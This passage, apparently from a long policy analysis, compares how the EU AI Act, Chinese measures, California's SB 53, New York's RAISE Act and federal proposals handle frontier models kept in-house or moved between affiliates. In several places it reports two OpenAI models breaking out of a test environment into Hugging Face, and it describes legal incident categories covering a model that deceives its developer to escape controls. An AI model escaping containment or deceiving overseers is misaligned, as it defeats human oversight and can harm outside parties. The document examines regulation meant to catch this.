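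This argument is partly persuasive, but it gives too little weight to the recital's exception for purely internal processes, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. Hardly anyone uses a model without a system around it, so the exception would have almost no effect if building a model into an internal system always counted as marketing it. The recital makes more sense if an in-house model counts as marketed only when it supports a process that is essential to a product or service, or that affects people's rights. The Commission's example is consistent with this reading.

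Even this narrower reading could fail in court. EU courts use recitals to interpret articles but not to depart from them, as Pistillo notes about a different recital. A developer could therefore argue that, despite Recital 97, it has not placed a model on the market if the model never left the company. The Commission could reply that the Act defines making available as supply for "distribution or use", which allows the recital's interpretation. No court seems to have decided the point.

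### Objections based on research and testing

The simplest objection is that Article 2(1)(a) mentions putting systems into service but not putting models into service, so lawmakers must have meant to leave in-house models out. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, rejects this in its summary of the memorandum, arguing that frontier developers build their in-house models into systems. That is a good answer, subject to the same exception in Recital 97.

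Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A frontier developer might claim this exemption for a model that does AI research, but a general-purpose model that also drafts contracts would not qualify, because the article requires that the developer build the model specifically for science. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research and confirms that other systems used in research remain covered by the Act.

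The Act does not define scientific research or product-oriented research, so Pistillo turns to EU chemicals law. There, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes improving a production process. He derives two tests from these definitions, the scale of the research and its purpose. Training a small model to behave deceptively in order to study deception would be scientific. Finding ways to use computer chips more efficiently in training would be product-oriented.

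He admits that neither test is reliable. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous, but it wasn't built to develop a product. EU data protection law also has special rules for scientific research, and it counts technological development and privately funded work as scientific. A discovery about how models learn may also end up in a product the next year.

A company that sells models would have trouble showing that its research model serves only science, since it has a commercial reason to use the results. A laboratory that sells nothing would have a better claim to the exemption even if its model were just as powerful, so the exemption depends more on the developer's business than on the model's danger.

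Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before anyone markets it or puts it into service. Pistillo argues that this covers work done *on* a model, not work done *with* it. If a developer uses model A to build model B, the exclusion covers B until its release but doesn't cover A, which is already in use. This is the natural reading, but it can be hard to tell when development ends. Anthropic, for instance, let its staff use several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during the late stages of training. A developer could describe months of ordinary work with an unfinished model as testing.

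### When the duty moves to another company

The Commission's 2025 guidelines also cover chains of companies. For example, an American developer might license a model to an American software company, which builds it into a product and sells the product in Germany. The model then reaches the EU market with the product, and the developer is normally the model's provider.

If the developer has excluded use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products, the software company becomes the provider of the model instead. It then has to publish a summary of training data it may never have seen and, for the largest models, assess systemic risks without having trained the model. It may be unable to carry out these duties. The developer can't shift them this way if it first supplied the model to the software company inside the EU.

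The guidelines do not specify how a developer makes an exclusion clear. Slaughter and May point out that other Commission guidance casts doubt on whether terms of use alone are enough. Meta's 2025 terms for Llama 4 partly excluded the EU. They withheld the rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from companies based in the EU, but let people there use products containing those models. This exclusion was probably less complete than the guidelines require.

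A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. Under the Commission's rough test, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations.

If the modifier does not know how much compute was used to train the original model and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the modifier's threshold at a third of the general threshold for systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. In this example, that lowers the modifier's threshold by two-thirds. A developer that keeps its training figures secret can therefore make customers who modify its model more likely to become providers.

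An organization that modifies an ordinary general-purpose model only has to document its own changes. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must meet all the systemic-risk duties for the new version. The original developer remains responsible for the original model. It cannot shift its duties by hiring a contractor to finish the training, because the guidelines treat work done on a provider's behalf as the provider's own. The Commission expected that few current modifications would reach the threshold.

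A developer might instead keep its largest model in-house and sell a smaller one trained to imitate it, which is called distillation. According to Slaughter and May, the guidelines do not count the computation used to train the large model toward the small model's total. If the large model took 5 × 10^25 operations and the small one 5 × 10^24, the small model would fall below the threshold for systemic risk. But the developer would struggle to argue that the large model was not essential to its product. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough.

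### Sharing a model within a corporate group

The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market do not include a transfer between companies in the same group. But the Commission interprets these examples in line with the Blue Guide, under which a transfer from a parent company to its subsidiary can count as supply.

Suppose an American developer gives its Irish subsidiary access to a model that nobody outside the group can use. The developer may provide this access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another over a network. The guidelines list supply through an API as a way of placing a model on the market, so the developer seems to have placed the model on the market. If it instead employed the same people through an Irish branch, there would be no transfer to a second party, because a branch is not a separate legal person.

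*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, weakens an argument the developer could make that the exception in Recital 97 for a company's "own model" and "purely internal processes" covers the whole group. Its rules on supervision refer to "providers forming part of the same undertaking", and in EU competition law an undertaking can be an entire corporate group. The phrase implies that two companies in one group can each be a provider. It also shows that lawmakers could write group-wide wording when they wanted to, but they did not add any to the definition of placing on the market.

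On a literal reading, separate incorporation can therefore end the exclusion for in-house models, as it can for devices that EU hospitals make for themselves. A court might be reluctant to let the duty depend on which company pays the staff. Until a court rules, a developer that wants to rely on the exclusion would be safer with a branch than with a subsidiary.

### What the Code of Practice asks about internal use

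Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they meet the Act's duties for models. The code's chapter on safety and security deals with internal use more directly than the Act does. The chapter lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Developers that sign the code agree to assess risks throughout a model's life and to continue developing or using the model only if they judge the risks acceptable.

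They also send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules. Under Measure 7.1, the report describes how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Under Measure 7.3, it also describes in general terms how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models.

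The report on a model for sale could therefore alert the AI Office to an unreleased model that helped build it. But the code does not widen the Act's scope. A high-level description might mention an unreleased model without revealing how capable it is, and a developer that sells nothing in the EU may not have to write a report.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models and order a provider to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

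The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It apparently prefers to start with informal talks. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes Commission guidance under which the office would use its formal powers when those talks are not enough.

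The July 2026 amendments did not change the three market definitions or the provisions that Pistillo discusses, but they made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose underlying model was made by the same developer or another company in its group. The office also has authority over companies in the group that use the system, and can inspect their premises in the EU and require them to explain how a system works. A developer therefore cannot divide supervision among national authorities by putting its model and its systems in different subsidiaries.

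The amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until the hiring rules start, a company that builds a hiring tool for itself does not have to meet them, although the duties for the model inside the tool may already apply.

The 2025 guidelines still appear to be the Commission's fullest statement on internal use. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (September 2026) warned companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act. That is sound advice, but the AI Office does not seem to have issued a public decision on the point.

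The AI Office may also find out about in-house models late. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese news outlet Yicai. The office now has a confidential channel through which people who work with developers can report violations, and this may be its best source on models that no customer has seen. By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

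There is no public evidence that a developer has kept a model in-house, or moved one between companies, to avoid the Act. That motive would be difficult to prove, because developers also hold models back to finish testing them, to save computing power or to stay ahead of competitors.

### China's boundary at the public

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, have a simpler scope. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They exclude companies, universities, research institutes and other organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering such a service to the public there. A developer can use a model of any size in-house without coming under the measures, even if its products depend on that model. The measures do cover a chatbot it opens to the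 public, and if a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also complete a security assessment and register the algorithm. Supplying a model through an API counts as providing a service, but the measures do not define "the public", so it is less clear whether they cover a developer whose only customers are businesses that use the model internally.

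## American frontier AI rules: release, internal use and affiliates

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. One of its main duties begins when a developer supplies a model to someone else, but several others apply even if the model never leaves the company. A similar law takes effect in New York on January 1, 2027. Federal rules and bills depend more on release, except export controls, which can apply to a company's own staff.

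### The duties in SB 53 and what triggers them

Under the definitions, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, a frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The law does not cover models below 10^26 operations, however capable they are. The total includes later fine-tuning, so a developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and uses another 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune it exceeds the threshold.

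A frontier developer cannot shed that status by withdrawing its models from the market, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, whereas a seller of American health records software stops being a developer if it no longer offers certified products. A frontier developer whose group earned over $500 million in the previous year counts as a large frontier developer and has more duties.

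| Duty | Who has it | What triggers it | Does it apply to a model kept in-house? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Training | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Every frontier developer | Training, followed by an incident | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report on the model | Every frontier developer, with more detail from large ones | Making the model available to a third party | No |
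| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Training and revenue | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments | Large frontier developers | Internal use | Yes |

A developer must publish the transparency report before or when it "deploys" a model, which means making it "available to a third party". The report covers information such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. Giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deploying it, so a developer can send a model to outside testers before publishing the report.

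The safety framework explains how a large developer handles catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk roughly as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. As Counsel Stack shows, the framework must cover the decision to release a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also cover the security of unreleased models and the risk that a model used internally gets around its overseers. The developer chooses its own risk thresholds but must follow the framework it publishes.

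A large developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does so every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office already has an online portal for these summaries, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that an earlier version of the bill required public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models. Legislators replaced this requirement with confidential summaries, one of several changes they made to answer opponents.

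Suppose a large developer finishes a model in January, lets its engineers use it for their daily work, and starts selling access in September. The state would receive summaries in about April and July, but the public would get its first report on the model in September. If the developer never sold access, the public might never learn that the model existed.

Incident reports do cover internal use, and the developer must state whether any was involved. It normally has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But the definition of an incident is narrow, and most of its categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment. The break-in probably did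 not qualify as an incident unless the models had also deceived OpenAI in this way.

The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report serious dangers. Legislators removed contractors from this protection before passing the bill, so if a developer moved its safety testing to an outside firm, fewer of the people who could report dangers would be protected.

### A training company with no revenue

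SB 53 adds up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, so a company can't avoid the $500 million threshold for large frontier developers through the simplest restructuring, which is to move training into a separate subsidiary. Suppose a company that earns $2 billion a year from AI services sets up a wholly owned subsidiary, with no customers or revenue, to train its next model. The subsidiary becomes a frontier developer when training starts, and it is a large one because the parent's $2 billion counts toward the threshold.

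The parent is still a frontier developer if it trained a frontier model in the past. Otherwise, it has no duties under SB 53, even though its revenue makes the subsidiary a large developer. The state would then have to enforce the law against a subsidiary with no income. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The parent could easily pay that on the subsidiary's behalf but might not have to.

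To escape the revenue test, the parent would have to give up control.

| Who owns the training company | Revenue that counts | Is it a large frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| The parent owns all of it | $2 billion | Yes |
| The parent's controlling shareholder owns it directly | $2 billion | Yes |
| The parent owns 30%, and other investors control it | None | No |
| The same, but it also licenses the model to its former parent for $450 million a year | $450 million | No |

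In the last two rows, the training company would still have to report incidents and to publish a basic transparency report when it licensed the model to its former parent. But it would not need a safety framework and would send the state no summaries of internal risks. The definitions do not explain what counts as control, so California could argue that a 30% owner controls the training company if the owner also provides all its computing power and is its only customer.

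Few developers would find this worthwhile, because they would have to give other investors control of their most valuable asset to avoid writing a framework and a few summaries a year. No developer is publicly known to have moved its training into another company to escape SB 53.

The revenue test also leaves out some developers that have not restructured. A new laboratory might raise $5 billion from investors, train a frontier model and sell nothing. Investment is not revenue, so the laboratory would not be a large developer and would not need a framework or summaries. It would not need a transparency report either, because it has not released the model. It would still have to report incidents, avoid misleading statements and follow the whistleblower rules. By contrast, a trading firm that earned $600 million on financial markets and trained a frontier model for its own use would have all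 the internal-use duties, even if it never sold any AI. The California Assembly committee notes that an earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million.

SB 53 refers to what the companies "collectively" earned, which also leaves unclear how to count payments within a group. If a parent earns $400 million from outside customers and pays its training subsidiary $150 million, their separate accounts add up to $550 million, but the group's combined accounts would show $400 million.

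### Is an affiliate a third party?

Suppose the wholly owned training company lets its parent's engineers use an unreleased model. The training company has deployed the model if the parent is a "third party", a term SB 53 does not define.

The law treats each developer as "a person", and a parent and its subsidiary are normally separate legal persons. Legislators also mentioned affiliates in the revenue test but not in the definition of deploying, which suggests that they did not mean to exempt transfers within a group. EU financial law has an express rule with a similar result for technology companies owned by banks.

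On the other hand, people would ordinarily call use within a corporate group internal. The transparency report includes a release date, supported languages and a way for people to contact the developer, which would make little sense if the only user were the developer's parent. This reading seems more likely to be right, but the text allows either.

Whether the parent counts as a third party determines who learns about the model. If it does, the training company has to publish a transparency report as soon as the parent's engineers get access. If it doesn't, the engineers' work should count as internal use, and the state should receive a confidential summary of the risks.

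A developer might try to avoid both duties by arguing that the parent is not a third party, because it belongs to the same group, and that the parent's work is not "internal" to the training company either. A court would probably be skeptical, because the law treats release and internal use as alternatives. However, SB 53 does not specify whether internal use means use inside one company or the whole group.

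The exclusion for development and evaluation covers a transfer made mainly to develop or evaluate "the frontier model", so an affiliate can test model A without A counting as deployed. If the affiliate instead uses A to write the code for model B, it is developing a different model, and the exclusion does not clearly apply. Pistillo draws a similar distinction under the EU's AI Act between work on a model and work with it.

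### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definitions of deploying, affiliates and large frontier developers, so it leaves the same doubt about whether an affiliate is a third party. It also requires a framework that covers internal use and summaries of internal risks every three months.

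But New York defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". A parent and its training company might therefore count as one person, and so as one developer, which would make the parent's use of the model clearly internal. The same argument might cover the 30% owner in the example above, if it planned the training with the other investors. The phrase could work as an anti-avoidance rule, although legislators may have meant it only as part of a general list of the kinds of organization the act covers.

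New York also requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement before it may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, whether or not it releases the model. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, which would help officials work out which companies are affiliates. Large developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes, so one that moved a finished model into a subsidiary would have to tell New York but not California. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the costs of running the program.

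The state office also has more power over reporting. A developer needs the office's agreement to send its risk summaries less often, and the office can write rules that require more reporting. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

The act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A chatbot sold nationwide meets this condition, but a model that runs on servers in Texas and is open only to staff in California probably does not. A developer can therefore avoid the act more easily with an in-house model than with a commercial one.

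The original RAISE Act would have covered a laboratory that sells nothing. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, according to Future of Privacy Forum. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* confirms that the amendments replaced this test with one based on revenue. The change spares companies from applying two different tests, but the old test was better suited to in-house models because a developer has to pay for computing power whether or not it has customers.

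### Federal rules and bills

The federal government has no general law on frontier models, but it intervened twice in June 2026. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which told agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under this framework, a developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar work, regardless of the developer's revenue or corporate structure.

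The order rules out using this part to create a mandatory license. The Center for American Progress, a policy group, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only" and works as a licensing system in practice. It reports that the administration apparently completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. A developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered, but a developer that never plans to share the model has no release date from which to count back 30 days.

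On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls against two models that Anthropic had already released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It barred the company from giving access to any foreign national, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees in the United States (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone in response. The government lifted the ban within weeks, according to the think tank CEPA.

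Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers disagree about whether access to a chatbot qualifies. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the government's legal authority plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful, because a customer sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The essay notes that the government might cite the risk that rivals would use these answers for distillation. However, the export rules do not treat merely potential access to technology as a release.

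The essay's argument does not cover a company's own engineers who can access the weights, because that access probably does count as a release of technology. The government's case is therefore stronger against some internal uses than against ordinary sales. Sending the weights to a branch or subsidiary abroad would also be an export in the usual sense. Choosing a branch would therefore not help a developer here, although it can under the EU's AI Act.

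Keeping a model in-house could still protect a developer in practice, because the Commerce Department named two specific models in its letter, and officials can only name models they know about.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that it covers anyone who develops an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". The Department of Energy could request a developer's code, training data and weights. The bill would bar developers from deploying a system without complying, but it defines deployment as releasing the system or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer". Kwon and Casper conclude that the ban cannot be used to enforce the bill against a developer that keeps its system in-house. Like the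 CLARITY Act, the bill will expire on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

If a new federal law replaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act with duties that began only at release, developers would no longer have to send anyone summaries of the risks from internal use.

| Rule or proposal | Can a developer avoid it by never releasing the model? |
|---|---|
| Transparency reports in California and New York | Yes, unless sharing the model with an affiliate counts as deploying it |
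| Safety frameworks and risk summaries in both states | No, if the group earned over $500 million in the previous year |
| New York's disclosure statement | No, if the group earned over $500 million and the model has a connection to New York |
| Federal voluntary framework | Yes, although taking part is optional anyway |
| Export controls | No, for transfers abroad and probably for foreign staff who handle the weights |
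| Hawley–Blumenthal bill: ban on non-compliant deployment | Yes |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill: providing code, data and weights on request | Not on paper, but the government may not know whom to ask |

### The gaps Kwon and Casper found

In January 2026, Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper compared SB 53, the RAISE Act, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the EU's AI Act, and found three gaps in how these measures treat internal use.

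The first is uncertain scope. California and New York both require a large developer to review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could refer to how many people use the model, how long they use it or how much the company relies on its work. A developer could let 500 engineers use a model every day and still describe the use as testing. This vagueness affects the review more than the risk summaries, because the duty to send summaries does not depend on how extensive the use is.

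Another gap comes from assessing a model at fixed times. A company that sells a model has reasons to keep each version stable, since customers build products on it, but an internal model can change every day. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then keeps training and connecting to new tools throughout February. By March it may be able to do much more, but each change was small, and the company decides which changes are large enough to require disclosure. The state would eventually receive the next summary, which might not describe the changes in any detail.

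Finally, regulators depend on the developer for information. Customers, researchers and journalists can find faults in a released model, but nobody outside the company can examine an internal one. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the government would already need to know that a company had a covered system before it could request information about it. New York's disclosure statements help by identifying large developers, but they do not list the models each one uses internally. Neither state has a way to check a company's summary against the underlying data.

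The circular problem may be less serious for finding developers than for finding models. Training with 10^26 operations takes a lot of expensive hardware, and most companies that can afford it are already well known. It would be much harder to discover that one of them had a second, stronger model that only its staff could use.

### Why internal use matters

Internal models can also be riskier to use than the versions a company sells. Kwon and Casper note that developers do research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Unlike a customer's chatbot, an internal model may have permission to change the company's code or start training new models.

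In October 2026 an internal Claude model found a faster way to solve 3-SAT, the computer science problem of deciding whether a set of simple logical conditions can all be true at once. Researchers had widely assumed that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of variables, and had used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that the model found the core of the algorithm with no human input.

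Anthropic chose to publish the algorithm. Suppose instead that a developer's internal model found a way to break a widely used form of encryption. The developer could read other people's encrypted data without releasing the model, so it would not have to publish a transparency report. The discovery would not be a critical safety incident under SB 53 unless someone used it to cause very serious harm. California might learn of it from a quarterly summary, but only if a large developer had trained the model with more than 10^26 operations and had assessed the discovery as a catastrophic risk.

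Internal use also affects how quickly the next models arrive. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that most of the speed-up likely came from AI helping with the research. Kwon and Casper had already cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. Some of this help may have come from models that customers could also use. At that pace, models would improve as much on these tasks in the three months between risk summaries as they previously did in six.

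METR could make this estimate because Anthropic gave it access to internal data. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that it understated the acceleration. A state official who received only a company's own summary would have had little chance of noticing such an understatement.

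## What the cases share, and how rules for frontier AI could be worded

The table below compares the main cases. Its last column shows whether anyone has observed a restructuring, whether industry asked for a looser definition, or whether people only feared that companies would restructure.

| Case | What triggers the duty | A structure outside it | Who holds the duty afterwards | Anti-avoidance rule | Restructuring |
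|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health records software | Developing or offering certified software | Hospital merges with the practice whose records it hosts | Hospital, under a provider's more lenient standard | One offer makes the whole organization a developer | Requested: organizations asked ONC for exemptions |
| US turnkey packages | Offering certified software | Manager supplies it in a mostly non-IT package | Medical practice, under the more lenient standard | Four conditions against relabeling | Feared by commenters |
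| US laboratory tests | Selling a test kit | One laboratory designs and runs the test | Laboratory, under rules that do not check whether the test identifies the disease | FDA required one entity to design and make the test; a court struck down a broader rule | Observed by the FDA, which described businesses claiming a link to a laboratory |
| EU hospital devices | Placing on the market or putting into service | Hospital makes and uses the device within one legal entity | Hospital, without an outside review | No transfers, no industrial scale, no equivalent on the market | None known |
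| US credit reports | Compiling data in order to furnish reports to others | Supplier of lending software has a different purpose | Nobody, for errors the software introduces | None | None known |
| US money transmission | Accepting and sending other people's money | Software that never holds customers' money | Often nobody | Criminal law covers transfers "by any and all means" | Observed: ShapeShift |
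| EU bank technology | Supplying banks, once authorities designate the supplier as critical | Supplier belongs to a bank and works mainly for its group | Bank, under its own supervisor | Authorities count a group's services together | None known |
| EU AI Act (models) | Placing on the market | Developer uses its model only for minor internal processes | Usually nobody | Recital 97 covers internal processes that a product depends on | None known |
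| California's SB 53 (public report on a model) | Making the model available to a third party | Developer keeps the model in-house | Developer, which sends the state confidential summaries if it is large | None for this duty | None known |

ShapeShift is the clearest example of a company that reorganized so that a definition no longer covered it. The change was also easy to make, because ShapeShift only had to send customers' orders to different software, whereas a hospital that merges with a practice takes on the practice's staff and debts. But one example can't establish a pattern. ShapeShift's change was also visible to customers, who could see that it had stopped checking identities, while a laboratory never has to explain why it didn't sell a kit.

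An AI developer that stopped selling access to its models would lose most of its revenue, so a duty that costs a few million dollars a year is unlikely to make it stop. Holding back only its newest model would cost it much less. Developers already hold back new models for a few months at a time for other reasons, such as testing.

### What remains when the duty ends

The most important difference between the cases is whether the organization that escapes the duty still has a regulator. If the diagnostic firm buys its 100 clinics, it also comes under the health authorities that license them. A bank that buys its data center company still has a banking supervisor, who can order repairs. In these fields, lawmakers could exclude professional users partly because another authority already supervised them.

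An AI developer that uses its own model to do research has no regulator equivalent to those that oversee hospitals. Data protection and employment laws still apply to it, but no authority licenses companies to do AI research or inspects how they do it. Likewise, no authority licensed or inspected the people who used Tornado Cash to move their own coins. An own-use exclusion that works tolerably for hospitals could therefore leave a frontier developer unsupervised.

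Having another regulator is not always enough, as the laboratory case shows. Before excluding a group of users, lawmakers would need to check whether the remaining regulator looks for the same harm.

The cases also differ in who gets hurt. A hospital's faulty software mostly harms the hospital's own patients, who can complain or sue, and their doctors may notice the mistake. If an internal AI model breaks into another company's computers, the victims may have no relationship with the developer and may not know the model exists. This weakens the usual reason for exempting software that an organization makes for its own use, which is that the user bears the risk.

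### Five structures and five wordings

Suppose a developer trains a powerful model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and lawmakers want someone to test it for catastrophic risks. The developer could organize its business in any of these ways:

1. It sells access to the model.
2. It uses the model only internally, for research and for trading on financial markets.
3. It gives the model to a wholly owned subsidiary that sells finished tax returns.
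4. It runs insurers' claims departments for them, with the model doing much of the work.
5. It splits into one company that trains the model and another that sells access to it, with the same owner controlling both.

Lawmakers are considering five rules:

- **Release.** A company must test any frontier model it makes available to a third party.
- **Release or use.** A company must test any frontier model it makes available to a third party or uses in its own work.
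- **Whole company.** A company that makes any frontier model available to a third party must test every frontier model it has.
- **Training.** Whoever trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must test it.
- **Corporate group.** If a company trains a frontier model, that company and every affiliate that holds or uses the model must make sure it is tested.

All of these rules except the training rule apply to models on an official list, and the developer's model is on it. The grid shows who would have to test the model.

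| Structure | Release | Release or use | Whole company | Training | Corporate group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells access | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Uses the model only internally | **Nobody** | Developer | **Nobody** | Developer | Developer |
| Subsidiary sells finished work | **Unclear** | Subsidiary, and perhaps developer | **Unclear** | Developer only | Both |
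| Runs clients' operations | **Unclear** | Developer | **Unclear** | Developer | Developer |
| Splits training and sales | Sales company, and perhaps training company | Sales company, and probably training company | Sales company, and perhaps training company | Training company only | Both |

A client who buys a tax return never uses the model, so the subsidiary has not made the model available to the client. The developer has made it available to the subsidiary, but the release rule covers this only if a subsidiary is a third party. If a court decided that a subsidiary isn't one, nobody would have to test a model that handles thousands of people's finances. Lawmakers could prevent this by wording the rule to cover "any other person, including an affiliate".

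When the developer runs an insurer's claims department, whether the release rule applies depends on who can use the model. If 30 of the insurer's employees can ask the model about a claim, the developer has given a third party access. If the developer cancels their logins and sends them a daily list of decisions instead, it has arguably released nothing, although the model decides the same claims. The American rule on health records avoids this problem by covering software deployed "by or for" others, and an AI law could use the same words. But if lawmakers also copied that rule's exclusion for management companies, with its more-than-half test, the developer could avoid the law by supplying enough staff and office space along with the model.

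The whole-company rule is stricter than the release rule for a developer that sells one model and keeps a stronger one in-house, because the developer has to test both. It doesn't cover a developer that sells no frontier models. A developer could also avoid it by splitting into a sales company that sells the weaker model and a training company that keeps the stronger one. If the sales company doesn't count as a third party, giving it the weaker model isn't a release, so the training company doesn't have to test the stronger one.

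The split could be even more effective if the release rule used the word "developer" instead of "company". The sales company could argue that it didn't develop the model, and the training company could argue that it didn't release the model.

### Counting computation

The training rule applies to the developer in all five structures because it does not depend on customers. But it covers only the company that trained the model. After the split, the sales company could remove the model's safeguards or connect the model to customers' bank accounts without having to retest it.

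The training rule also requires lawmakers to decide how to count computation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes compute thresholds as simple but imprecise. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, say lawmakers would have to decide whether to count the computation used to generate artificial training data or to repeat part of a training run that failed, and what should happen if a model keeps learning after customers start using it.

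Suppose a successful training run took 8.5 × 10^25 operations, generating the artificial data took 10^25, and a failed attempt took another 10^25. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, just over the threshold. Leaving out either the data or the failed attempt lowers it to 9.5 × 10^25, so nobody has to test the model. States may count differently, so a model could be covered in one state and not in another. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from an advocacy group, reports that three states have already passed laws requiring frontier safety frameworks.

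Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask about internal use. A developer might use a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, then use that design to train a second model that stays below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the second model counts because the first one helped create it, and whether the answer changes if human researchers also contributed a lot.

A computation threshold may also miss models that are dangerous for other reasons. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many larger models in coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Such models improve with more computing power to work through a question, which does not count as training. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called the law's 10^26 threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that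 it might not cover some powerful models.

The threshold still has practical advantages. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that very large training runs need scarce chips and energy, which regulators can track. That advantage shrinks as developers get more of their progress from other methods. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote for the state, adds that developers can estimate the computation before building a model, and that data center operators may be able to verify the figure. But it advises against using training computation alone.

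### Combining the wordings

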